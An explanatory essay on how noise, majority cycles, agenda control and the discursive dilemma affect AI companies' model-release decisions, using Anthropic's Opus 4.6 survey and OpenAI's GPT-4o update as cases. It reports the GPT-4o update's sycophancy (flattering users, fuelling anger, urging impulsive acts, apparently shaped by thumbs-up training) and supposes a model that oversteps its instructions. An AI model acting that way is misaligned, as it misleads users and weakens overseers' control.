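AI companies rarely publish what individual reviewers thought, but Anthropic has disclosed something close to it in its *system cards*, the documents it publishes with each model release to describe the model and its tests. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic's tests for automated AI research included an "internal model use survey". The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a similar entry.

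The February 2026 staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually well documented. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could automate AI research and therefore needed AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) protections. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's test scores had roughly reached the level at which the company could no longer easily rule out that ability, so it relied mainly on qualitative impressions and the survey. One internal team wrote up the evidence, another criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the final determination.

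Sixteen employees answered the survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and its *scaffolding*, the software that lets it carry out longer tasks. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

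Eleven of the sixteen people chose the lowest answer and five didn't. If Anthropic had asked only two of them, picked at random, there would have been about a 46% chance that one chose the lowest answer and the other didn't. Their views may have differed more than their answers did, since an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.

Anthropic then contacted the five and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it, and Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one, which METR (2026) called a significant issue. METR's more accurate version was that fifteen people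 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

Anthropic's two explanations are both plausible and describe noise. People with different thresholds in mind are judging different things, which is a common source of pattern noise. Someone who changes their answer after rethinking the same evidence shows something like occasion noise.

Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, or might have changed their minds if asked about their answers. Correcting only the errors that overstate risk will push the result toward lower risk, even if every conversation is fair. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it worried that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

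METR also thought the wording could have lowered the answers. Anthropic had titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff that it was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. The label above the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". If that wording biased everyone in the same direction, comparing the sixteen answers with one another wouldn't reveal it.

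The respondents may not have had the same evidence. Each relied at least partly on their own experience with the model, and METR asked Anthropic to describe in future what access people had and for how long. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from differences in what people had seen rather than in how they judged it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it didn't think Anthropic's evidence established this. METR relied on its own evaluations and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi also thought Anthropic could release the model under its existing protections, but complained that the process had come down to "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions".

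In July 2026, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Opus 5, was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. The amount of noise in such a judgment depends on how the company reached it, so the spread of answers on Opus 4.6 was worth publishing.

Whom a company surveys also matters. In METR's survey of AI use, published in May (METR, 2026), its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup for how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR suspects this is because its staff know of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains. The groups may have gained different amounts, so the gap may not all be level noise. But a company could easily get different answers about the same model depending on whether it surveyed only sceptics or only enthusiasts.

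### Why holistic judgment leaves room for noise

OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about thresholds, like Anthropic's qualitative impressions, leaves several choices to the reviewer. Suppose a model answers written questions about pathogens better than most experts, but volunteers who use it in a laboratory do no better than those who don't. One reviewer may trust the laboratory result because it is closer to real misuse, while another may think the volunteers were too inexperienced to use the model well. Even if they agree on the evidence, they may disagree on how likely serious harm must be for the model to cross the threshold. Neither reviewer would be breaking a rule, because the policy doesn't specify how to make these choices.

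Vague criteria are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. The study assessed only published policies, so companies may have more precise criteria internally.

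The obvious alternative is a numerical cutoff, which any two reviewers would apply in the same way. Anthropic had cutoffs for Opus 4.6, but they stopped being useful once the model reached them, because good scores on those tests no longer showed whether it could do a researcher's job. A company could have kept to the numbers and treated the model as over the threshold. That would have removed the variation between reviewers, but it would have required expensive protections for a model that both Anthropic and METR thought couldn't automate research. It is also hard to agree on better cutoffs because the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

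Anthropic partly avoided this problem with its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. The company had promised to write a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and to meet the standard required for models above the threshold. Noise in judging whether a model had crossed the threshold therefore couldn't affect whether there was a report. The judgment still affected the other protections, and Opus 4.6 launched under ASL-3.

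### The noise audit

A *noise audit* means giving the same files to separate reviewers or panels and comparing their decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the 2014 NeurIPS experiment as a type of noise audit.

England's Health Research Authority oversees 67 research ethics committees. A few times a year, it audits their consistency by sending around twenty of them a real application that has already been decided, with the researchers' permission. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed two rounds of these audits. In the first, fifteen committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or answers before approving it, and six gave an unfavourable one. In the second, on sleep boxes for newborn babies, twenty committees split fifteen to five.

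Trace and Kolstoe also compared the issues that committees raised. The fifteen committees in the first round raised 130 distinct issues, but only eight of those came up in more than half the committees. The minutes often didn't make clear why one committee was merely cautious and another opposed. An audit that recorded only verdicts would have missed most of this.

The method has weaknesses that would also affect an audit at an AI company. Committees knew they were taking part in an exercise, and some seemed to overcompensate by making too many comments, while others made strangely few. They also couldn't question the researchers, whose answers might have changed some verdicts. The herbal medicine trial was contentious and produced less agreement about the issues than the sleep boxes did, so an audit that used only easy files would make a company look more consistent than it is.

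For model releases, the company might take six old files, including some borderline ones, remove the original decisions and give each file to four panels. Each reviewer would write down a judgment before any discussion, which is also a useful safeguard in ordinary reviews. Some reviewers would see a file again months later, to measure how much their own judgments vary (occasion noise). Staff would recognise a famous model from its test results, so the company would have to alter the details or invent some files. It would also have to limit who could see dangerous information about weapons or security flaws, which might leave too few qualified people for four panels.

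No frontier AI company seems to have published a noise audit of its sign-off decisions, though some may have run one privately. Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 comes closest among the documents described here. Sixteen people answered the same question about the same model, but they didn't work from a common file, and Anthropic questioned only some of them again.

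## Shifting majorities and the order of the questions

A company could remove all the noise from its reviewers' judgments and still make contradictory decisions. Even if every team ranks the options in a stable, consistent order, majorities can prefer option A to B, B to C, and C to A. The outcome then depends on the order in which someone puts the options to a vote.

### A cycle among three teams

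Suppose three teams have to choose between releasing a model to everyone (R), releasing it only to vetted users (V) and holding it (H). They rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | R | V | H |
| Safeguards | V | H | R |
| Alignment research | H | R | V |

The product team wants as many customers as possible and would rather have a few than none. The safeguards team knows its filters miss some requests for help with weapons, so it is comfortable with customers whose identity the company has checked but thinks a full release is the worst outcome. The alignment researchers want more time to study the model, which sometimes oversteps its instructions. If the company won't wait, they prefer a full release to one limited to vetted businesses, because the public version can only do short tasks, while those businesses would let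 the model work for hours inside their own systems.

Now compare the options in pairs:

- R beats V, because product and alignment research prefer it.
- V beats H, because product and safeguards prefer it.
- H beats R, because safeguards and alignment research prefer it.

This is a *majority cycle*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever option the company chooses, two of the three teams would prefer the same other option.

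Suppose the chair holds two votes, the first between two of the options and the second between the winner and the remaining option. If each team votes for the option it prefers, the results are:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| R or V | R | R or H | H |
| V or H | V | V or R | R |
| H or R | H | H or V | V |

The option that enters the vote last always wins. A chair who wants a full release can therefore settle the matter by opening with what sounds like a harmless preliminary question: "If we don't release to everyone, should we release to vetted users or hold?"

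Teams that foresee this can vote differently. The safeguards team can work out that V would lose to R in the second vote, so it votes for H in the first even though it prefers V. H then wins both votes. But if every team looks ahead like this, a chair who wants R can still get it by saving V for last. The first vote is then between H and R. The teams know that H would lose to V in the second vote, so they are in effect choosing between V and R, and two of them prefer R.

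### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule might seem to be the obvious fix. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules can turn any set of individual rankings into a sensible group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists his conditions, which are roughly these:

- The rule works for every possible combination of coherent individual rankings.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
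- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher too.
- There is no one person whose preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when a group of two or more people has at least three options. Majority voting fails the second condition. Giving two points to each team's first choice and one to its second fails the fifth condition. It also wouldn't help here, because R, V and H would get three points each.

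OpenAI avoids the problem by leaving the decision to its chief executive, which violates the fourth condition. The chief executive's own ranking won't cycle if it is coherent. But a chief executive who wants to follow the teams still has to work out what they want as a group, and will run into the same cycle.

Arrow considered only rankings, because he saw no meaningful way to compare how strongly different people feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes grades as a way to avoid his result. If each team scored every option from 0 to 10, the company could average the scores, and averages can't form a cycle. But the averages wouldn't mean much unless a 6 meant about the same thing to every team. Strict and lenient reviewers use such scales differently, so the company would remove the risk of a cycle but be more exposed to noise.

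### How likely is a cycle?

Arrow's theorem does not establish how often cycles occur. There are six ways to rank three options, so three teams can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle requires each option to come first for one team, second for another and third for the remaining one. Two sets of three rankings meet this condition, and each set can be assigned to the teams in six ways, giving 12 cyclic combinations, or about 5.6% of the total.

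The figure rises towards 8.8% with more reviewers, but adding options raises it more. In simulations with 25 voters, no option beat all the others in about 8% of cases with three options, 24% with five and 48% with ten.

All of these figures assume that every ranking is equally likely and that the teams rank independently, which is doubtful because teams in one company read the same test results. If the results are reassuring, most teams will put R first, and an option that two of three teams put first beats every other option.

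However, companies set up these teams to worry about different things. If each team has a different favourite, eight combinations of rankings remain and two of them are cyclic, so the chance of a cycle rises to 25%. The 5.6% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular panel.

### A line from cautious to permissive

The economist Duncan Black showed that cycles can't happen when preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that the options lie along a line, here from cautious to permissive (H, V, R), and each team likes options less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. With an odd number of teams, the favourite of the middle (median) team then beats every other option.

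With three options, the test is whether any team ranks the middle one last. In the example, alignment research does. If it ranked the options H, V, R instead, V would beat each of the others two to one, and the order of the votes wouldn't matter as long as the teams voted for what they preferred. Rearranging the options on the line wouldn't make the original example pass, because each option is some team's last choice.

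Release disputes don't obviously fit on one line, because several concerns are involved and they can favour different options. This is one plausible way to rank the options by each concern:

| Concern | Best to worst | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | H, V, R | Fewer strangers can ask for dangerous help |
| Loss of control | H, R, V | Vetted businesses give the model longer tasks and more access |
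| Security | V, H, R | Defenders can fix flaws before attackers get the model |
| Benefits to users | R, V, H | More people can use it |

V comes last only in the ranking based on loss of control. If vetted users got the same restricted version as everyone else, a limited release would just mean fewer people using the model. That ranking would then probably be H, V, R, and all four concerns would fit on the line. A cycle becomes possible when the limited release goes to fewer people but gives them a more powerful product. Companies have a reason to do this, since they can most easily trust vetted customers with extra capabilities.

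Discussion might lead the teams to see the dispute as one between caution and permissiveness. The political scientist Sean Ingham is sceptical. In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (2013), he argues that a group must agree that only one consideration matters, not just agree on which considerations are relevant. He describes an experiment in which deliberation brought participants' preferences closer to being single-peaked along one line. But one option could already beat all the others before deliberation began, so the experiment couldn't show whether deliberation can end a cycle.

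### When the options vary by degree

Real release plans are rarely limited to three options. A company can make small changes to the length of testing, the number of customers and the strictness of the filters. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that, in such cases, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any starting point to almost any other option. He first showed this for people who prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal, in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), and then proved it under weaker assumptions in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). As McKelvey points out, the votes can even lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative.

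An example with twelve days of testing shows how this can happen. Three teams test for misuse, loss of control and security, and each cares only about how many days it gets. The chair starts from an equal split and proposes three changes, one after another:

| Proposal | Misuse | Loss of control | Security | Teams that gain from the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| First change | 5 | 5 | 0 | Misuse, loss of control |
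| Second change | 6 | 0 | 1 | Misuse, security |
| Third change | 0 | 1 | 2 | Loss of control, security |

Each change passes by two votes to one. At the end, every team has fewer days than it started with, and nine of the twelve days go unused.

In a real meeting, someone would point this out and propose going back to the equal split, and everyone would agree. The chair has this power only if nobody else can make proposals, the chair knows what each team wants, and the teams vote on each proposal without considering what later proposals will lead to.

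Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found another limit. When people vote for whichever option is closer to their ideal, moving a group towards the centre of its members' views is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. A chair is more likely to get a slightly shorter delay than an outcome every team thinks is reckless.

### Do real groups cycle?

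In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued that cycles are so common that the idea of what "the people" want is often meaningless, because a different majority would have overturned whatever they chose. One of his examples was the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery in territory the United States gained from Mexico. Riker reconstructed the preferences of House members and concluded that their majorities were cyclic.

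Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that such cases are rare. He also cited laboratory experiments in which committees reached stable decisions even though, on his reading, the theory predicted endless change.

Ingham thinks Mackie confused two meanings of "cycle". In the first, a group keeps replacing one decision with another until it returns to where it started. In the second, a group sticks to one decision even though a majority would have preferred something else. The theorems concern the second meaning, so a stable decision doesn't disprove them. Similarly, a company may keep a model on hold for months even though most of its teams would prefer a limited release.

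For national elections, the evidence now favours Mackie. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries to reconstruct how voters ranked parties or candidates. They found no cycles in the 212 parliamentary elections and only one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru's 2011 election. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

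Majority cycles seem to be more common in small groups, such as a panel of seven, than in large electorates. Among more than 10,000 non-political polls on an online voting service, cycles appeared in 17% of those with at least 10 votes but in 1.2% of those with at least 300. A review of 37 studies found cycles in 25 of 265 elections of all sizes, or 9.4%, though researchers are more likely to write about an election that had a cycle.

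Barbaro and Kurella suggest that national voters avoid cycles because one or a few political divisions shape most of their preferences. A release panel may have no equivalent of left and right. Ingham notes that evidence about short lists of options has little bearing on choices that vary by degree. Riker's worry may therefore be more justified for a release panel than for the elections he wrote about, but nobody seems to have measured it.

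### Stability through procedure

Majorities can easily overturn decisions, yet most committees settle on something. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's explanation was that committees' procedures limit what they can vote on. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) considered groups that vote on one aspect of a decision at a time. The options on each aspect form a line, so Black's result applies.

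Suppose three teams disagree about how long to test a model and how many customers should get it:

| | Weeks of testing | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0 | 100% |
| Safeguards | 4 | 10% |
| Alignment research | 10 | 40% |
| Median | 4 | 40% |

If they vote on the two questions separately, they will settle on four weeks and 40%, and no majority will want to change either number on its own, though a majority may still want to change both. Suppose each team prefers whichever package is closer to its ideal, and a week matters as much as ten percentage points. Product and alignment research would then both prefer five weeks and 60%. The original decision stands only because the procedure doesn't let them propose changing both numbers at once.

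The order of the two questions matters only if a team's answer to one depends on the answer to the other, as it often does in release decisions. A team might accept a release to a hundred vetted customers without further testing but want ten more weeks of testing before a full release, so its vote on testing depends on what it expects the group to decide about access. Splitting a decision into separate questions can also produce contradictory answers, even when a majority supports each one.

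Laboratory evidence supports the idea that groups settle on outcomes that are stable under their procedures. In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) studied committees under ordinary majority rule and under a closed rule. In every case, the committees' choices were fairly close to the *core*, the set of outcomes that no group with enough power under the rules to replace them would want to replace.

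Riker replied to Shepsle that procedures are themselves chosen. People who keep losing under a procedure will try to change it, so a disagreement over outcomes becomes one over rules. A company's leaders can often change the rules without a vote, so procedure may keep the company's decisions steady for as long as they are content with the results.

### Agenda power in practice

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried to use an agenda to steer a real decision. Their large flying club had to choose its fleet of aircraft, and earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members had strong, conflicting opinions and would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine designed the agenda as a series of questions that they expected to lead to the fleet they wanted,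 and the club chose that fleet.

The club might have chosen that fleet anyway, so Plott and Levine also tested their ideas on laboratory committees. They concluded that controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control the decision in some circumstances, but they didn't yet know how wide that range of circumstances was.

People may not notice or mind when someone steers their group's decision. Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* showed that someone who designs the voting rules and the powers of subcommittees and chairs can lead a group to the outcome they prefer. Participants in the experiments thought the process was fair. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a known series of proposals, sometimes in an order that the chair controlled. Chairs openly arranged the order in their own favour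 but faced only weak punishment, partly because they returned other members' support more often than ordinary members did. Members also traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals. If the same happened on a release panel, a model could have a better chance of approval because it came up early in the year.

### Deadlines, fast tracks and what reaches the panel

In a company, the most effective way to control the agenda may be to leave an option off it. In the original cycle, removing any one option determines the result:

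| Option missing | Remaining vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | R or V | R |
| Release to vetted users | H or R | H |
| Full release | V or H | V |

Deadlines can remove options without anyone intending to influence the decision. If the company has announced a launch date, managers may stop treating a hold as realistic, and full release wins. If the system for checking customers isn't ready in time, limited release is no longer possible, and the same three teams choose to hold the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no plain "do not release" among its options, which matters for the same reason.

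A fast track can have a similar effect by splitting one decision into two. Suppose a company has a quick review for limited releases. The teams compare V with H and approve V. A month later, they consider only whether to release the model to everyone, and R beats V. Each decision had majority support, yet the company has fully released a model that a majority preferred all along to hold rather than release fully. The second decision may be justified if the limited release produced reassuring evidence, but if nobody's ranking has changed, the full release results only from the sequence of decisions.

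Someone also decides which cases get a full review. OpenAI has this discretion over its internal sign-offs, but there is no public evidence that anyone there has used it to get a particular result.

Most companies don't appear to settle these questions by formal vote. The "majority" is usually the weight of opinion that a leader sees in meetings, reports and messages. Agendas still matter without a vote. Levine and Plott point out in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) that groups often narrow their options by common consent, or let the chair do it, before choosing among what is left.

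A leader may ask on Monday whether to release the model fully or only to vetted users, and most teams favour a full release. On Thursday the leader asks whether to release it fully or hold it, and most teams favour a hold. It looks to the leader as if people changed their minds or gave in to pressure, when they have only answered a different question. The leader could check this by asking every team to rank all the options at once. OpenAI hasn't published any such rankings for the Astra models, so outsiders can't tell whether its teams' majority preferences formed a cycle over GPT-6.1 Astra or the teams simply agreed that it wasn't ready.

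## Agreement on the reasons, disagreement on the verdict

A panel can contradict itself even on a single yes-or-no decision. Companies often make a release depend on several conditions. For each condition, most reviewers may agree that it is met, while most also oppose the release.

### A release rule with two conditions

Suppose a company releases a model only if the safeguards against misuse are good enough and the evidence about its alignment is good enough. Three reviewers all accept this rule but judge the model differently:

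| | Misuse safeguards suffice? | Alignment evidence suffices? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The panel approves the model if the chair asks about the two conditions, but holds it if the chair asks about the release. This is the *discursive dilemma*, in which a majority accepts each reason for a conclusion but a majority also rejects the conclusion. Legal scholars first described it in courts. Most judges may find that there was a valid contract, and most may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, yet most may find the defendant not liable.

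A reviewer can answer the two questions in four ways, so three reviewers can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The dilemma arises only when one reviewer accepts both conditions, one accepts only the misuse safeguards and one accepts only the alignment evidence. The three reviewers can fill these roles in six ways. If all combinations are equally likely, the chance of a dilemma is 6 in 64, or 9.4%.

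On the same assumption, List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculates that the chance is about 22% with eleven reviewers and approaches 25% in large groups. The dilemma is rarer if reviewers who accept one condition tend to accept the other too, and it can't happen if reviewers differ only in strictness, because the middle reviewer then agrees with the majority on every question. The dilemma requires pattern noise, where one reviewer worries about filters and another about alignment. According to *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021), it is unclear whether the problem is a significant concern in practice.

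Longer lists of conditions can make this dilemma more likely. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of accepting each condition, independently of the other conditions and reviewers, three reviewers face a dilemma about 10% of the time with two conditions and 33% of the time with five. With three conditions, each reviewer might reject a different one. Every condition would then pass by two votes to one, even though all three reviewers would oppose the release.

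### List and Pettit's theorem

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit asked whether a better way of combining the answers could prevent this. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, start from three standards that they assume each member's own answers meet, and that the group's answers should meet too:

- *Completeness*: for every statement, the group accepts either the statement or its negation.
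- *Consistency*: the group never accepts both.
- *Deductive closure*: the group accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted.

They then set three conditions for the method of combining answers:

- *Universal domain*: the method works for every possible combination of coherent individual answers.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which person gave which set of answers.
- *Systematicity*: the method treats all statements alike, so two statements with the same supporters get the same result.

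List and Pettit proved that no method can satisfy all six requirements when two or more people judge each of two separate statements and also whether both are true. The theorem resembles Arrow's, but it applies to linked judgments instead of rankings. It covers simple majorities, two-thirds rules and many other methods.

The three reviewers in the table are enough to show why. Exactly two of them accept each of these statements:

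- The misuse safeguards suffice.
- The alignment evidence suffices.
- The safeguards and the evidence do not both suffice.

Anonymity and systematicity together mean that statements with equal support get the same result, so the panel must accept all three statements or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the panel accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that both safeguards suffice, because it has rejected the opposite. It must then also accept that the misuse safeguards suffice, which contradicts its decision to accept none of the three.

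The same argument works for any larger odd number of reviewers if we add pairs in which one person accepts both conditions and the other rejects both. With an even number, the panel can tie on whether both conditions hold, and it would then have to accept both answers or neither.

A company therefore has to give up at least one requirement. If it gives up systematicity, some questions take priority over others. In *reason-based voting*, the panel votes on the conditions and the verdict follows from the results. In *verdict-based voting*, it votes only on the release. The panel could also vote on alignment and on the release, and infer its position on the misuse safeguards from those two results. In the example, it would accept the alignment evidence, reject the release and have to conclude that the misuse safeguards are inadequate, although two of the three reviewers think they are adequate.

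Reviewers may disagree about which questions should come first. One might be confident that the filters work and want to base the decision on that. Another might be more confident that the model isn't ready than about any claim regarding its filters, and take this as a sign that some test has missed something. List and Pettit see no independent feature that makes one question a premise and another a conclusion.

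Letting one person decide, as OpenAI does, gives up anonymity. But a chief executive who relies on the advisory group can still face the dilemma. In the example, the chair could truthfully report either that each condition has majority support or that most members oppose the release.

Discussion might bring the reviewers' views close enough together that the problem doesn't arise, which amounts to giving up universal domain. List and Pettit point out that this works if the reviewers can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. No arrangement of the reviewers in the example meets this condition.

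The company could also give up completeness by requiring a larger majority. If there are *k* questions, a group that accepts only statements with more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes will never contradict itself. With three questions, a statement needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three reviewers on a panel of three or at least seven on a panel of nine. The panel in the example would not reach a decision on any question, so the company would have to apply its default rule on whether to release the model.

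### Which vote is more accurate?

Suppose each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of being right about each condition, and all their mistakes are independent. The chance that a majority is right about one condition is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784.

In reason-based voting, the panel releases a safe model only if the majority is right about both conditions. The chance of this is 0.784², or about 61%. If the model fails one condition, the panel releases it only if the majority is wrong about that condition and right about the other. The chance is 0.216 × 0.784, or about 17%.

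In verdict-based voting, each reviewer has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance of voting to release a safe model, so the chance that at least two of the three do is 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51, or about 49%. For a model that fails one condition, each reviewer has a 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 chance of voting for release, and the chance that at least two do is 0.21³ + 3 × 0.21² × 0.79, or about 11%.

The same calculation for eleven reviewers gives a wider gap:

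| Reviewers | Vote on | Safe models released | Models failing one condition released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reasons | 61% | 17% |
| 3 | Verdict | 49% | 11% |
| 11 | Reasons | 85% | 7% |
| 11 | Verdict | 47% | 1% |

The two methods disagree only when a dilemma occurs. Reason-based voting then releases the model, so it releases more models overall, both safe and unsafe. Adding reviewers doesn't help verdict-based voting release safe models here, because each reviewer is slightly more likely than not to vote against release. List shows that this happens whenever each reviewer's chance of being right about each condition is below the square root of one half, or about 71%.

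In *Democracy and Argument*, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz compare how often each method reaches the right decision overall, and find that reason-based voting usually does better. Verdict-based voting can do better when there are few reviewers, they aren't very reliable and most cases fail the standard. With three reviewers who are right 70% of the time, the two methods are equally accurate when each condition holds for about half of all models. If each holds for 80% of models, reason-based voting is right 70% of the time and verdict-based voting 63%. If each holds for only 30%, the figures are 87% and 89%.

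Most models that reach a release panel probably meet each condition, since teams have worked on them beforehand. That favours reason-based voting, but only if wrongly releasing a model is no worse than wrongly holding one.

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, allow the two types of error to have different weights. In their model, reason-based voting does better for any panel size if the two error rates are weighted equally. In the three-reviewer example, it leads to the release of about 13 more of every 100 safe models, but also 5.6 more of every 100 models that fail one condition. Verdict-based voting is therefore preferable only if wrongly releasing a model is given more than about 2.3 times the weight of wrongly holding one.

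Whether to vote on the verdict or on the reasons depends on how common each kind of model is and how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong hold. If four-fifths of models are safe and the rest fail one condition, voting on the verdict is better only if a wrong release is more than about nine times as bad as a wrong hold. It easily could be if the model might help someone make a biological weapon, since a hold may delay the launch by only a few weeks. If the company could reverse the fault in a day, voting on the reasons looks better.

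Bovens and Rabinowicz also distinguish between reaching the right decision and reaching it for the right reasons. Suppose a model has weak misuse safeguards but good alignment evidence. With three reviewers, reason-based voting correctly holds the model 83% of the time, but the panel is right about both conditions only 61% of the time. About 5% of the time, the panel accepts the weak safeguards and rejects the good alignment evidence. The company might then spend a month on alignment and bring the model back with the same weak filters. Under verdict-based voting, a majority is right about both conditions only 49% of the time, and the team has no agreed reason for the hold.

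Reason-based voting also lets people vote strategically, as Bovens and Rabinowicz note. For example, Reviewer B, who opposes the release, could stop it by voting that the misuse safeguards are inadequate, despite thinking they are good enough. Verdict-based voting gives B no reason to do this, but it hides whether reviewers applied the company's conditions or had some other concern.

The result of reason-based voting can also depend on how finely the company divides the reasons. Suppose misuse safeguards suffice if either the filters or the customer checks are strong enough. One reviewer trusts only the filters, another trusts only the customer checks, and the third trusts neither. Two of the three think the safeguards suffice. But if the chair asks about filters and customer checks separately, the reviewers reject each by two votes to one, and the panel concludes that the safeguards don't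 suffice.

All these percentages assume that reviewers make independent mistakes. Neither way of voting would correct a mistake that they share.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

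OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch:

- *Offline evaluations*, which use set questions to test things like maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- *A/B tests*, in which a small number of users tried the new version, suggested that people liked it.
- *Safety evaluations* that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for faults such as deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.
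- *Expert testers*, who talked with the model at length before launch, were less positive. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

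Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too quick to validate users, and had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if staff discussed the problem on Slack but didn't name it in their test results. A manager can more easily dismiss a complaint that a model feels "off" than a complaint that it flatters people.

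OpenAI considered holding the update because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The blogger Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the experts.

The A/B tests were probably weaker evidence than they seemed, because they drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had begun using as an additional training signal. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up would tend to do well in the tests whether or not its answers were good for people.

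The case partly resembles the discursive dilemma, because most of the separate checks favoured release while some of the people who judged the model's behaviour as a whole had doubts. OpenAI in effect gave the separate checks priority. It could instead have taken the testers' doubts as a sign that its evaluations were missing something.

But neither account shows that a majority accepted each reason while a majority opposed the launch. The test results and the testers' opinions weren't votes on the same questions, and OpenAI had no rule that good evaluations and happy users together were enough for a release. It had conflicting evidence and gave more weight to the users than to the experts. A single manager with the same evidence could have made the same mistake, so the case is mainly about how OpenAI weighed the evidence.

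Afterwards, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block the launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence or indirect measurements even if the A/B tests looked good, and said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in 2026 is the kind of decision these commitments allow, but OpenAI's public explanation doesn't show whether they played a part.

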